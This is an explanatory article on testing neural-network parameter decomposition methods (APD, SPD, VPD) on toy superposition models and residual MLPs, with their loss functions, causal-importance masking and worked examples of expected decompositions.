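# Testing neural network decomposition methods on small sparse-feature and residual networks

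## Why decomposition methods are tried on small networks first

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. The methods split a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into parts meant to match the network's separate mechanisms. A mechanism here is a part of the weights that does one job and that the network needs only on some inputs. Researchers first run these methods on toy models, which are very small networks that are trained on artificial tasks and whose inner workings a person can know or work out.

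### Weights, features and superposition

A layer stores its weights in a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. With the weights 2 and −1, for instance, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A neuron takes one such sum, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The toy models use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 2 stays 2 and −2 becomes 0.

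Many networks, including language models, add a layer's output to its input and pass the sum to the next layer. This running total is called the residual stream. If it holds (1, 0) and a layer outputs (0, 3), the next layer receives (1, 3). A residual MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network built this way from small layers of neurons.

The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one. It measures how much of the input lies along one direction, the reading direction, and outputs that amount along another, the writing direction. With reading direction (1, 0) and writing direction (2, 3), the input (5, 7) becomes 5 × (2, 3) = (10, 15), and the 7 has no effect. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the newer decomposition methods use these, called subcomponents, as their building blocks.

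In the toy tests, a feature is one input variable that is usually zero and occasionally active. The word is harder to define in general. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and were tentative even about the one they preferred. In their experiments, they set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew its value at random between 0 and 1. They chose sparse inputs because most properties are absent most of the time, just as most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

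Sparsity makes superposition possible. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

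If the five overlapping directions each have length 1, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature active at value 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes this interference but also reduces the active feature's reading to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at value 1, each cancels most of the other. The bias then pushes both readings below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero for them, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31. A network can tolerate such collisions only if they are rare, and it also needs the nonlinearity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two sparse features are stored in a single dimension, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

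### No list of correct parts

Researchers need methods for decomposing networks into parts because neurons don't match jobs one to one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single job may extend over several attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text) or several layers. Neurons can also share work so that a layer computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

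In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that its neurons combine different functions. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers. Changing those weights would change the output on inputs that call for the fact, but one could set them to zero on all other inputs without affecting it. Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the network that can be removed in this way.

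A weight matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, so arithmetic alone can't identify the parts a network uses. Singular value decomposition, the textbook method for splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, returns at most as many pieces as the matrix has rank. It returns two pieces for a matrix that maps five features into two dimensions, where we would want five. Decomposition methods therefore train their candidate parts so that the parts add up to the original weights, each part is simple, and any given input needs only a few of them.

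Parts could meet all of these demands and still be the wrong ones, and in a large trained network nobody has the right ones to compare them with. One substitute is to check whether separate runs agree. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a small language model's handling of two common lines of Python code, first together and then one at a time. The joint run gave 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them strongly matched one from the separate runs. This is decent evidence that the result does not depend on the exact choice of inputs, but it cannot rule out an error that every run repeats. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper worry in a footnote to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which is that one would first have to accept, on philosophical grounds, that networks beyond the toy scale have true mechanisms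 at all.

### From superposition to language models

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built their toy models in September 2022 to show that superposition occurs in trained networks, not to test decomposition methods. Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI safety start-up Conjecture, adapted the idea to test sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild their input from a few active units. In *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from directions they had chosen and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered those directions.

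In January 2025 Braun and colleagues moved from decomposing activations to decomposing weights with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which they tested on three kinds of toy model. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced SPD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. SPD needs less compute than APD and works more reliably, and they tested it on the same toy models and some harder ones. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to decompose a complete language model for the first time, one with 67 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey published targeted parameter decomposition (tPD) in July 2026. It recovers only the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs, and they too tested it on toy models first. The 2022 network is also still used for its original purpose. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses it, with all features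 equally important, to study when a network of a given width represents every feature and when it leaves some out.

### What a small network makes possible

One reason to start with small networks is that testers can specify the correct decomposition before running the method. Sharkey told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that a toy model can have a true decomposition "because you made it that way". In the network with five features and two dimensions, an input with one active feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so Braun and colleagues expected five parts, one per column.

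With an expected answer, researchers can catch mistakes that don't show up in the loss, the error score that training minimizes. In the Conjecture report, autoencoders whose penalty on active units was too low could rebuild their inputs well and still miss the true directions, which nobody would have noticed from the reconstruction error alone. But an expected answer is only as good as the reasoning behind it. When Bushnaq and colleagues set out to test SPD, they had two candidate answers for one matrix of a residual MLP and were unsure which was right.

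Toy runs also take little compute, which matters because testing a decomposition method requires many runs. The matrix in the smallest toy model has ten weights. The two matrices that SPD had to split in a one-layer residual MLP have 100,000 weights in total, compared with about 28 million in the 2026 language model, not counting the tables that turn words into vectors. A full decomposition of that residual MLP took Vigouroux and Sharkey about 2,500 training steps. APD nearly required small networks because each of its components is as large as the whole network, so in the worst case its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights.

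Repeating an experiment matters because the result can depend on random starting values and on settings that interact. In the Conjecture experiments, the best penalty changed with the number of units in the autoencoder, so the researchers had to search over both at once.

A toy test exercises the whole chain: training the target model (the network to take apart), decomposing it, predicting which parts matter on each input, and scoring the result. A stage can seem to work on its own and still cause the others to fail. In SPD, a small auxiliary network gives every subcomponent a causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of that subcomponent must be kept on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if training rewarded only faithful output, this auxiliary network could do perfectly well by outputting 1 for every subcomponent on every input. The reconstruction error would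 be excellent, but the decomposition would be worthless. This fault is easy to see on a toy model, because an input with one active feature should need one subcomponent of the first matrix, and the importances would mark all of them as needed.

When a run fails, a small network makes it easier to find out why. Testers can switch on one feature at a time and list the subcomponents with high importance. Bushnaq and colleagues could tell from such lists whether they had set the penalty on importance too low, in which case many subcomponents have high importance for one feature, or too high, in which case importances fall below 1 and the output error rises.

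Researchers can still misread signs of a mistake in toy-data results. The Conjecture plots, made from toy data, showed that larger autoencoders needed larger penalties. One of the researchers later wrote that they had divided the penalty by the number of units, which weakened it as the autoencoders grew, and that a collaborator on a later project had spotted the mistake. This probably accounts for at least part of the pattern.

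### Two uses of one test

Researchers run the same toy test for two purposes, which are easy to confuse. The more modest one is to check that the code and the training work. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked three of the 100 features of a residual MLP, expected three mechanisms in its input matrix, and found exactly three. This gave them reason to think their implementation worked as designed, and they went on to language models. A toy model can serve this purpose without resembling a language model, as long as the correct answer is undisputed and the run is short enough to repeat after every change to the code.

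The ambitious purpose is to gather evidence that the method finds real mechanisms. This works only if the expected answer is true of the trained toy model and the toy model resembles larger networks in the ways that matter, and neither is guaranteed.

Testers design the task, but training sets the weights, so the network may solve the task in a way nobody planned. Sharkey raised a more basic doubt in the conversation with Filan, which is that even a network designed by hand may have no true decomposition, only a number of equivalent descriptions, of which the designer's happens to be the shortest and simplest. If so, a method passes the test by finding the shortest description. Braun and colleagues derived APD's criteria from the principle that the shortest description is the best one, so the method and the expected answer would rest on the same premise, and their agreement would be weaker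 evidence than agreement between independent sources.

It is harder still to show that a small network resembles a real one. Elhage and colleagues had no list of real features to copy, so they made data whose features were sparse, more numerous than neurons and unequal in importance, as they believed real features to be. They called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and suspected that the pentagons and other tidy shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Such data also favour the methods under test, because a method that searches for parts which few inputs need has an easier task when the data were designed to contain them.

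The sparse autoencoder passed its test on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. But when researchers at Conjecture applied it to a six-layer language model, the same diagnostic plots looked so different that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. The possible causes they listed included autoencoders that were too small, noise in real activations, and features with no single fixed direction. One of the researchers later strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

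The method also worked beyond the toy setting, since two other projects used it in 2023 to extract interpretable units from language models. But the same retrospective acknowledged that the directions a sparse autoencoder finds are probably not the ones most relevant to how the network functions. The artificial data could not have settled that question, because it contained directions but no network that used them. Sharkey told Filan that dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders was one of the two lines of thought that led to APD and to decomposing the weights themselves.

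## The procedure under test: splitting weights and learning which parts matter

APD, SPD and VPD all start with a trained target model and keep its weights fixed while a second round of training adjusts a set of candidate parts. The methods differ mainly in how they determine which parts are needed for a given input, and in how strictly they test that selection.

### What the parts have to satisfy

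Braun and colleagues call the three requirements for the parts faithfulness (they sum to the target model's weights), minimality (the model needs only a few of them for any one input) and simplicity (each contains as little machinery as possible). The later methods keep all three requirements.

Each of these requirements rules out worthless decompositions that the others allow. If parts needn't be simple, the whole network can count as a single part, since it sums to the weights and every input needs exactly one part. If inputs may need many parts, every individual weight can be a part. If the parts needn't sum to the weights, they can come from a different network that produces the same outputs.

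Requiring the components to sum to the original weights also limits how finely a method can split those weights. Researchers can keep adding units to a sparse autoencoder and getting narrower, more rarely active ones, even for a layer that only applies one linear map. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components can't multiply in this way, because extra components would make the sum differ from the original weights.

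Minimality and simplicity pull against each other, and Braun and colleagues settle the balance by counting bits. Suppose there is a numbered list of C components. Describing what the network did on one input takes log₂C bits to name each component it needed, plus α bits for every rank-one piece inside that component:

description length = Σ (log₂C + α × rank), summed over the components that the input needs

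If there are 128 components, naming one takes 7 bits. With α set to 8, two rank-one pieces that an input needs together take 30 bits as separate components and 23 as one merged component. If an input needs only one of the pieces, the merged component still takes 23 bits, while the single piece would take 15. Merging therefore reduces the average number of bits only if more than about 53% of the inputs that need either piece need both. With α at 0, merging would always be favored until the whole network was one component, and with a very large α, every component would stay at rank one. The number of parts in the best decomposition therefore depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses, and this makes it harder to compare the decomposition with a single right answer.

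Defining which components are needed for an input is also harder than it looks. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training input, each able to reproduce the target model's output on its own input, plus one last component that makes the sum come out right. Keeping only the component for the current input gives a perfect output, but this decomposition is just a lookup table that could be built without looking inside the network. Deleting only some of the other components exposes the flaw, because those that remain disturb the output.

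The methods count a part as unneeded on an input only if removing it, wholly or partly and in any combination with the other unneeded parts, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every case is impossible, because twenty unneeded parts already allow more than a million combinations of complete removals, and partial removals make the number infinite. Each method approximates the check in its own way.

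### APD: full-size components and a quota

Each APD component, P_c, holds one number for every weight being decomposed. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the components.

To estimate which components an input needs, APD uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. If one multiplies this rate by the component's own number for that weight, and adds up the results over all weights, one gets an estimate of how far the output would move without the component. APD combines these estimates over all d outputs into one attribution score:

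A_c(x) = √( (1/d) × Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂f_o/∂w) × P_c,w )² )

Here x is the input, w runs over the weights and o over the outputs f_o.

APD then keeps the k components with the highest scores, adds them up and runs the input through the resulting network. The minimality loss is the difference between this network's output and the target model's. Reducing this loss makes the selected components better at handling that input, which should raise their scores on similar inputs. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so an input with three active features can use more components than an input with none. For the residual MLPs, Braun and colleagues also trained the network of selected components to match the target model's neuron activations, because it might otherwise reach the same outputs by a different computation.

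The simplicity loss is a stand-in for rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the sizes of the pieces that singular value decomposition returns. Rank moves in whole steps and so gives training no slope to follow. APD instead adds up the singular values λ after raising each to a power p:

simplicity loss = Σ λ^p, summed over every matrix in the selected components

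This sum comes from the Schatten norm, a measure of matrix size. When p is below 1, minimizing the sum favours matrices with a few large singular values. With p = 0.5, for instance, the sum is 1.41 for a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, and 2 for one with singular values 1 and 1. APD minimizes a weighted sum of the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity losses.

### Memory, quotas and misleading gradients

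Full-size components take up a lot of memory. The one-layer residual MLP has two matrices of 50 × 1,000 weights, or 100,000 weights in all. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components for the network's 100 features because some components fall out of use during training. Written out in full, these components hold 130 × 100,000 = 13 million numbers. Braun and colleagues stored each component's matrices as sums of rank-one pieces, which reduces the computation needed for the simplicity loss but saves memory only if the rank is also limited. At full rank, the pieces hold 13.65 million numbers.

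SPD uses 100 rank-one pieces for each of the two matrices. Each piece consists of a vector of 1,000 numbers and a vector of 50, so the 200 pieces contain 210,000 numbers in total. The small networks that predict each piece's importance add fewer than 10,000.

The quota k causes a different problem, because the number of active features varies from batch to batch. In the residual MLP, each of the 100 features is active 1% of the time, so an input has one active feature on average, which suggests k = 1. When a batch has more active features than this quota allows, training rewards components that handle two features at once. Braun and colleagues avoided this by raising k to 1.28. Most batches then had fewer active features than the quota allowed, and APD used the excess by spreading one feature's computation over several components. Neither value was quite right, even though the task's designers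 knew exactly how often each feature occurred. In a language model those frequencies are unknown, so nobody would know what value of k to start with.

The attribution scores can also be wrong, because they use gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, to estimate the effect of removing a whole component. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from component A and −3 from component B. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and would still output 0 after a small change to either component. Both components therefore get a score of zero. But removing B would raise the output to 2, so APD would rank B at the bottom even though it is necessary on this input.

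Such errors can reinforce themselves. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper, a wrong score selects the wrong component, and training then adapts that component to perform the computation. The minimality loss does not correct components outside the quota on that input. Running the reduced network also tests only one combination of removals, in which every unselected component is removed completely.

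### SPD: rank-one pieces with a learned importance

SPD replaces the full-size components with subcomponents, each confined to one matrix and to rank one. For a weight matrix W,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over c = 1 to C

where V_c is the reading direction of subcomponent c, U_c is its writing direction, and U_c V_cᵀ is the rank-one matrix that they define. C can be larger than the rank of W, so SPD can look for five parts in a matrix with only two rows. It leaves biases alone, as APD does, and treats them as always active.

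Because subcomponents can't exceed rank one, SPD needs no simplicity loss. However, it splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices into multiple subcomponents, and researchers then have to notice that these are always important together. On toy models they can do this by eye. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering procedure that merges subcomponents when this shortens a description whose length is measured much as in the formula above.

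The central quantity in SPD is causal importance, g, which is the lowest fraction of its full strength to which a subcomponent can be scaled down on a given input. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay at full strength, one with g = 0.4 can be scaled down to 40%, and one with g = 0 can be removed partly or entirely. The importances on an input are correct if the output stays approximately the same for every combination of reductions they permit.

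Importance in this sense is a property of a set of parts, and removing a single part doesn't always reveal it. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can be causally important even if the output survives its removal, because some networks compensate for a lost part. For example, if two parts can each do the same job, the network can lose either but not both, so at least one of them needs a high importance.

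Measuring importance by trying all the removals would take far too long, so SPD trains a function to predict it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which adapts SPD to language models, also describes importance as how far one can ablate (scale down or remove) a subcomponent.

The prediction starts from the subcomponent's inner activation, which measures how much of the vector a entering the matrix lies along the reading direction:

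h_c(x) = V_c · a(x)

This single number goes into a small MLP, γ_c, with one hidden layer, and each subcomponent has its own. A hard sigmoid, σ, then turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged:

g_c(x) = σ(γ_c(h_c(x)))

If the MLP returns −0.4, the importance is 0, and if it returns 1.7, the importance is 1. An ordinary sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, would only approach 0 and 1. The hard sigmoid is flat outside the range from 0 to 1, so training has no gradient there, and a subcomponent whose MLP returned −0.4 on every input might never recover. SPD therefore gives the flat parts a slope of 0.01, below 0 when it computes masks and above 1 when it computes the penalty on importance. The slope below 0 allowed slightly negative masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues later found that these made training unstable. In VPD they kept the slope for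 the gradient but stopped masks from going below 0.

### Random masks and four losses

SPD doesn't use the importances directly as masks. For each subcomponent and input it draws a random number r, uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets the mask to

m = g + (1 − g) × r

The masked matrix is the sum of the subcomponents, each multiplied by its mask. The mask is always 1 when the importance g is 1, and it equals r when g is 0. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, an introduction to SPD by Goodfire, the interpretability company that released it, compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. Unlike a Jenga player, SPD acts on many subcomponents at once and usually removes only part of each.

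The formula also lets training correct the importances. When g rises by a small amount, the mask rises by (1 − r) times that amount. So if a low mask damages the output, the gradient of the error passes back through the mask and raises g. This gradient reaches nearly every subcomponent on every input, including those with an importance of 0, so a subcomponent that SPD has wrongly marked as unneeded can recover in a way that APD's quota did not allow.

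Training minimizes a sum of four losses. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, with N the number of weights in the target model:

faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ (W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ)², summed over every entry of every matrix

The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the output of the masked network, whose weights are W′(r), with that of the target model:

stochastic reconstruction = (1/S) × Σ D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) ), summed over S random draws of r

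The difference measure D is the mean squared error for toy models and, for language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough, since training runs for thousands of steps and each uses a new draw.

Masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD also computes a layerwise version. It masks one matrix at a time, leaves the other L − 1 as they were, and still measures the error at the network's output:

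layerwise reconstruction = (1/(L × S)) × Σ D( f(x | only matrix l masked), f(x | W) ), summed over all L matrices and S draws

This shouldn't change which decomposition is best. If the subcomponents sum to the original weights, leaving a matrix unmasked is the same as drawing r = 1 for every subcomponent in it, and the stochastic loss already covers that case.

The last of the four is the importance-minimality loss, which penalizes every importance above 0:

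importance minimality = Σ |g_c(x)|^p, summed over all subcomponents of all matrices

The total is

SPD loss = faithfulness + β₁ × stochastic reconstruction + β₂ × layerwise reconstruction + β₃ × importance minimality

where β₁, β₂ and β₃ are weights that the researcher sets.

In each training step, SPD draws a batch of inputs, runs the target model on them, and records the outputs and the vector that enters each matrix. It computes the importances from these vectors, so the masks can't distort them. Then it draws the random numbers and runs the network again, once with all matrices masked and once for each matrix with only that matrix masked. Finally, it adds up the losses and adjusts the reading directions, writing directions and importance MLPs together.

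### What the losses reward

The importance-minimality loss rules out the trivial solution of setting g to 1 everywhere. Every mask would then be 1, and any subcomponents with the right sum, even random ones, would reconstruct the output perfectly. But with 20 subcomponents, the penalty would be 20 on every input, compared with 1 for a decomposition that needs only one subcomponent per input. Setting every g to 0 would avoid the penalty, but the random numbers would then rescale every subcomponent, and the reconstruction losses would rise.

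This pressure can pick out one split among many with the same sum. For example, a matrix that copies two features to two outputs is the sum of a subcomponent that copies the first feature and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of a subcomponent that reads and writes along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) and one that does so along (0.71, −0.71).

When only the first feature is active, the input is (1, 0) and the copying split needs one subcomponent. In the diagonal split, one subcomponent contributes (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0.5, −0.5), so the output is right only if both stay at full strength. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the copying split needs 0.1 subcomponents per input on average and the diagonal split needs 0.195. SPD can only separate mechanisms if some inputs require one without the other. If both features were always active, at random values, both splits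 would need two subcomponents on practically every input, and the penalty would not favor either split.

The penalty also lowers the importance of necessary subcomponents, so one that should have an importance of 1 may end up at 0.95. This does little harm, because its mask then lies between 0.95 and 1. The subcomponent loses at most 5% of its strength in a masked run, and the mask can always be set to 1 to avoid any reduction. Its weights keep their full size because the penalty acts on g, not on U and V. APD's simplicity loss, by contrast, shrinks the weights. The faithfulness loss counteracts this, and other components may have to make up the difference.

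Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doesn't lower the penalty either. It would in a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty on activations, where one unit with activation 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two units with activation 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. But importance measures whether the network can do without a subcomponent, whatever its size. If both halves are necessary, each has an importance near 1, and the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2. Lowering each importance to 0.5 would allow masks that remove up to half of their combined output. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is probably why SPD works even with p above 1, a range that researchers avoid when training sparse autoencoders.

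If there were no noise and unneeded mechanisms had no effect on the output, even a β₃ barely above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. In real networks in superposition, inactive mechanisms still slightly affect the output, so the researcher has to find a workable β₃ by trial and error.

### VPD: an exact sum and a penalty on frequent use

SPD only requires that the subcomponents approximately sum to W, and whatever they leave out is missing from the masked network. VPD adds the remainder as an extra part for each matrix, the Δ-component:

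Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

The sum is now exact at every point in training. But Δ can have any rank and could hide a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore fix its importance at 0, which lets the masks remove any amount of it. Any useful computation inside Δ should then show up as reconstruction error. They also penalize the size of Δ, using SPD's faithfulness formula.

VPD also has a new importance function. Each of SPD's MLPs receives only its own subcomponent's inner activation, which is enough for the standard toy models but not for text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the example of a text that contains the word "bank" twice. Separate MLPs would have to give both occurrences the same importance, although the later one probably matters more for the output. The paper therefore adds a small attention layer that brings in information from other positions. VPD instead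 uses a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict all importances together from the activations at every layer and position.

A further change deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If two rank-one pieces share a writing direction, their sum also has rank one, because U V_Aᵀ + U V_Bᵀ = U (V_A + V_B)ᵀ. If the two are never needed on the same input, SPD's importance penalty does not favor separating them, because the merged piece is important exactly as often as the two separate pieces put together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its inner activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits that the importance penalty alone would leave in eight bundles of eight.

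VPD discourages such bundles with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. If s_c is the sum of |g_c|^p over the n positions in a batch, then

frequency minimality = (1/n) × Σ s_c × log₂(1 + s_c), summed over all subcomponents

In a batch of eight positions, a merged subcomponent that is fully important at four of them incurs a penalty of 1.16. Two separate subcomponents, each fully important at two positions, incur a total penalty of 0.79. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm partly by description length, since a frequently used part needs more precise numbers to keep the total error down, but they say they arrived at the formula largely by experiment.

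### Random masks against worst-case masks

The most important change in VPD is how it chooses r. SPD draws r at random, which gives a good estimate of the average error. But a part counts as unneeded only if the error is small for every permitted combination, and a rare harmful combination barely affects the average.

Two parts are enough to show the problem. Suppose that on some input part A adds 10 to what a ReLU neuron receives, part B subtracts 10, and the neuron's bias is −9. With both parts in place the neuron receives −9 and outputs 0. With both removed it also receives −9 and outputs 0, so removing them together reveals nothing. If both have an importance of 0, their masks equal their random numbers, and the neuron outputs

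ReLU(10 × r_A − 10 × r_B − 9)

This is above 0 only when r_A exceeds r_B by more than 0.9, which happens in one of 200 random draws. The average squared error is about 0.0008. But if A is kept and B is removed, the neuron outputs 1, and the squared error is 1,200 times the average. Giving B an importance of 1 would solve the problem, but training will do this only if it increases the importance penalty by less than the 0.0008 it removes from the error.

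VPD looks for such combinations on purpose. It starts from some choice of r, computes how the reconstruction error changes with each r, moves every r in the direction that increases the error, and cuts off any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. After a few of these steps it trains the subcomponents and importances against the masks it has reached:

adversarial reconstruction = the largest D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) ) that the search over r can find

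The full objective is a weighted sum of this loss, SPD's stochastic reconstruction loss, the importance and frequency penalties, and the penalty on Δ. VPD keeps random masks because they prevent training from stalling early on and from neglecting the average case. Vigouroux and Sharkey also use both kinds of mask in tPD. VPD drops the separate layerwise loss and masks a random selection of matrices in each run, which covers more varied combinations without an extra run for every matrix.

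Bushnaq and colleagues write that random masks were enough on many toy models. They recognized how much the worst case mattered only when they moved to larger networks. There, decompositions trained only on random masks could produce outputs worse than random guessing when the masks were badly chosen. The toy tests that SPD had passed mostly did not reveal this problem.

The search can also fail to find large errors. In the example with A and B, the neuron's output stays at 0 until r_A exceeds r_B by 0.9, so the error on that input has no slope for the search to follow until it has almost reached the values it is looking for. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive and expect that others can improve it.

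A perfect search would have the opposite problem of making mechanisms look necessary when the network is hardly using them. If 100 inactive mechanisms each leak into an output, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01, the leaks cancel when nothing is masked. Random masks typically produce an error of about 0.03, but a search that keeps all the positive leaks and removes all the negative ones produces an error of 0.5.

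To prevent this, VPD makes it hard for the search to tailor r to one input. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they run a new search and apply the same r to every text in the batch, which favors values of r that do damage on many texts. In training, each place in the batch has its own r, but VPD keeps these values from one batch to the next while the texts change. This also takes less compute than starting a new search at every step. But the search could get stuck at values of r that no longer do much damage, so they start a new one for evaluation.

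Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much of this testing a decomposition should withstand, but they suggest judging it by the removals researchers would realistically make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology needs to know that deleting the biology subcomponents won't change the model's output on other subjects. A combination of removals that does damage only on one odd input matters much less.

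## Sparse-feature networks: building one, deriving the expected answer and scoring the result

The simplest network researchers use to test parameter decomposition is the toy model of superposition (TMS), which Elhage and colleagues designed to compress its input and then reconstruct it. TMS has only one weight matrix, so researchers can work out the expected answer on paper.

### The network and its data

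The network computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the input, with one number per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W has one column per feature and one row per hidden dimension. Multiplying x by W adds up the columns, each weighted by the value of its feature, and the sum is the hidden vector. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the hidden vector by Wᵀ gives one reading per feature, which measures how much of the vector lies along that feature's column. The bias b and the ReLU then remove small readings. Training adjusts W and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

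TMS 5-2 has five features and two hidden dimensions, so W has ten weights. TMS 40-10 has 40 features and ten hidden dimensions, so its W has 400. In both networks, each feature is active with probability 0.05, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and is otherwise 0.

This makes inputs with two or more active features much more common in TMS 40-10 than in TMS 5-2. In TMS 5-2, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and about 2% have two or more. In TMS 40-10, inputs have two active features on average, and 60% have at least two.

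### One part per column

Braun and colleagues expected one part per column of W, because the network multiplies every other column by zero when only feature c is active:

Z_c = W_c e_cᵀ

Here W_c is column c of W, and e_c is a list with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Z_c is the same size as W, with column c of W in its usual place and zeros elsewhere. These matrices sum to W, and each has rank one. Strictly speaking, the mechanism for feature c also includes entry c of the bias, which both methods leave unchanged.

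It's less obvious that the network doesn't need the other columns, because it uses W twice. This is easy to check in the idealized pentagon, where the columns have length 1 and are set 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.309.

Suppose feature 1 is active at 0.8 and the rest are 0. The hidden vector is then 0.8 times column 1, and the readings are 0.8 for feature 1, 0.25 for its two neighbors and −0.65 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature 1 is 0.49 and the other four outputs are 0.

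We can multiply each of the other four columns by its own mask between 0 and 1. In the first use of W, these columns multiply inputs of 0, so the masks have no effect. In the second use, a mask can only move a reading closer to zero. None of the four readings was high enough to overcome the bias before masking, and none is after masking. The output therefore stays exactly the same for every combination of masks, as the definition of an unneeded part requires.

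### Collisions and the floor under the loss

The argument fails when features collide. If features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, the absent feature 2 between them has a reading of 0.618 and a spurious output of 0.31. Masking column 2 in the second use of W shrinks this output, and a mask of 0.5 or less removes it, even though the expected answer counts column 2 as unneeded on this input.

The reconstruction loss penalizes this because it compares the masked network's output with the target model's. The target model is wrong on this input, so the masked output is arguably better. A correct decomposition can avoid the penalty only by marking column 2 as important when feature 2 is absent.

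Training may well do that if Wᵀ has subcomponents of its own. SPD's importance function for column 2 receives only the reading of 0.618, which would be the same if feature 2 were active at 0.618 and all the others were 0. The function gives the same output in both cases, so it can't follow the rule that a column is important only when its feature is present.

If the importances do follow that rule, interference sets a minimum reconstruction loss. This minimum is very low for the idealized pentagon, because two features interfere in this way only if they aren't neighbors and their values sum to more than 1, which happens on about one input in 190. With random masks, the mean squared error from this interference is roughly 0.00001 over all inputs.

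A trained pentagon can produce spurious outputs even when no other feature is active. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a mathematical study of the same network, lists a pentagon solution with columns of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28. A single feature active at 1 then produces a reading of 0.42 on each neighbor, and the bias reduces this to a spurious output of 0.14. Spurious outputs occur whenever the active feature's value is above about 0.67, which is the case for a third of the inputs with one active feature, and they raise the floor to about 0.00015.

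So Braun and colleagues were right to say only that the output would be "almost identical" without the other columns. To tune SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating this floor, the error that interference could plausibly cause, and then choosing settings that keep the reconstruction losses no higher than that.

### Other ways to split the same matrix

Singular value decomposition gives only two pieces here because the directions they write to must be mutually perpendicular, and a two-dimensional space has at most two such directions.

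For an exact pentagon, the singular value decomposition doesn't give a unique pair of components. Both singular values are 1.58, so any perpendicular pair of writing directions works equally well. If we choose column 1 as the first writing direction, the matching reading direction is (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20), which mixes all five features.

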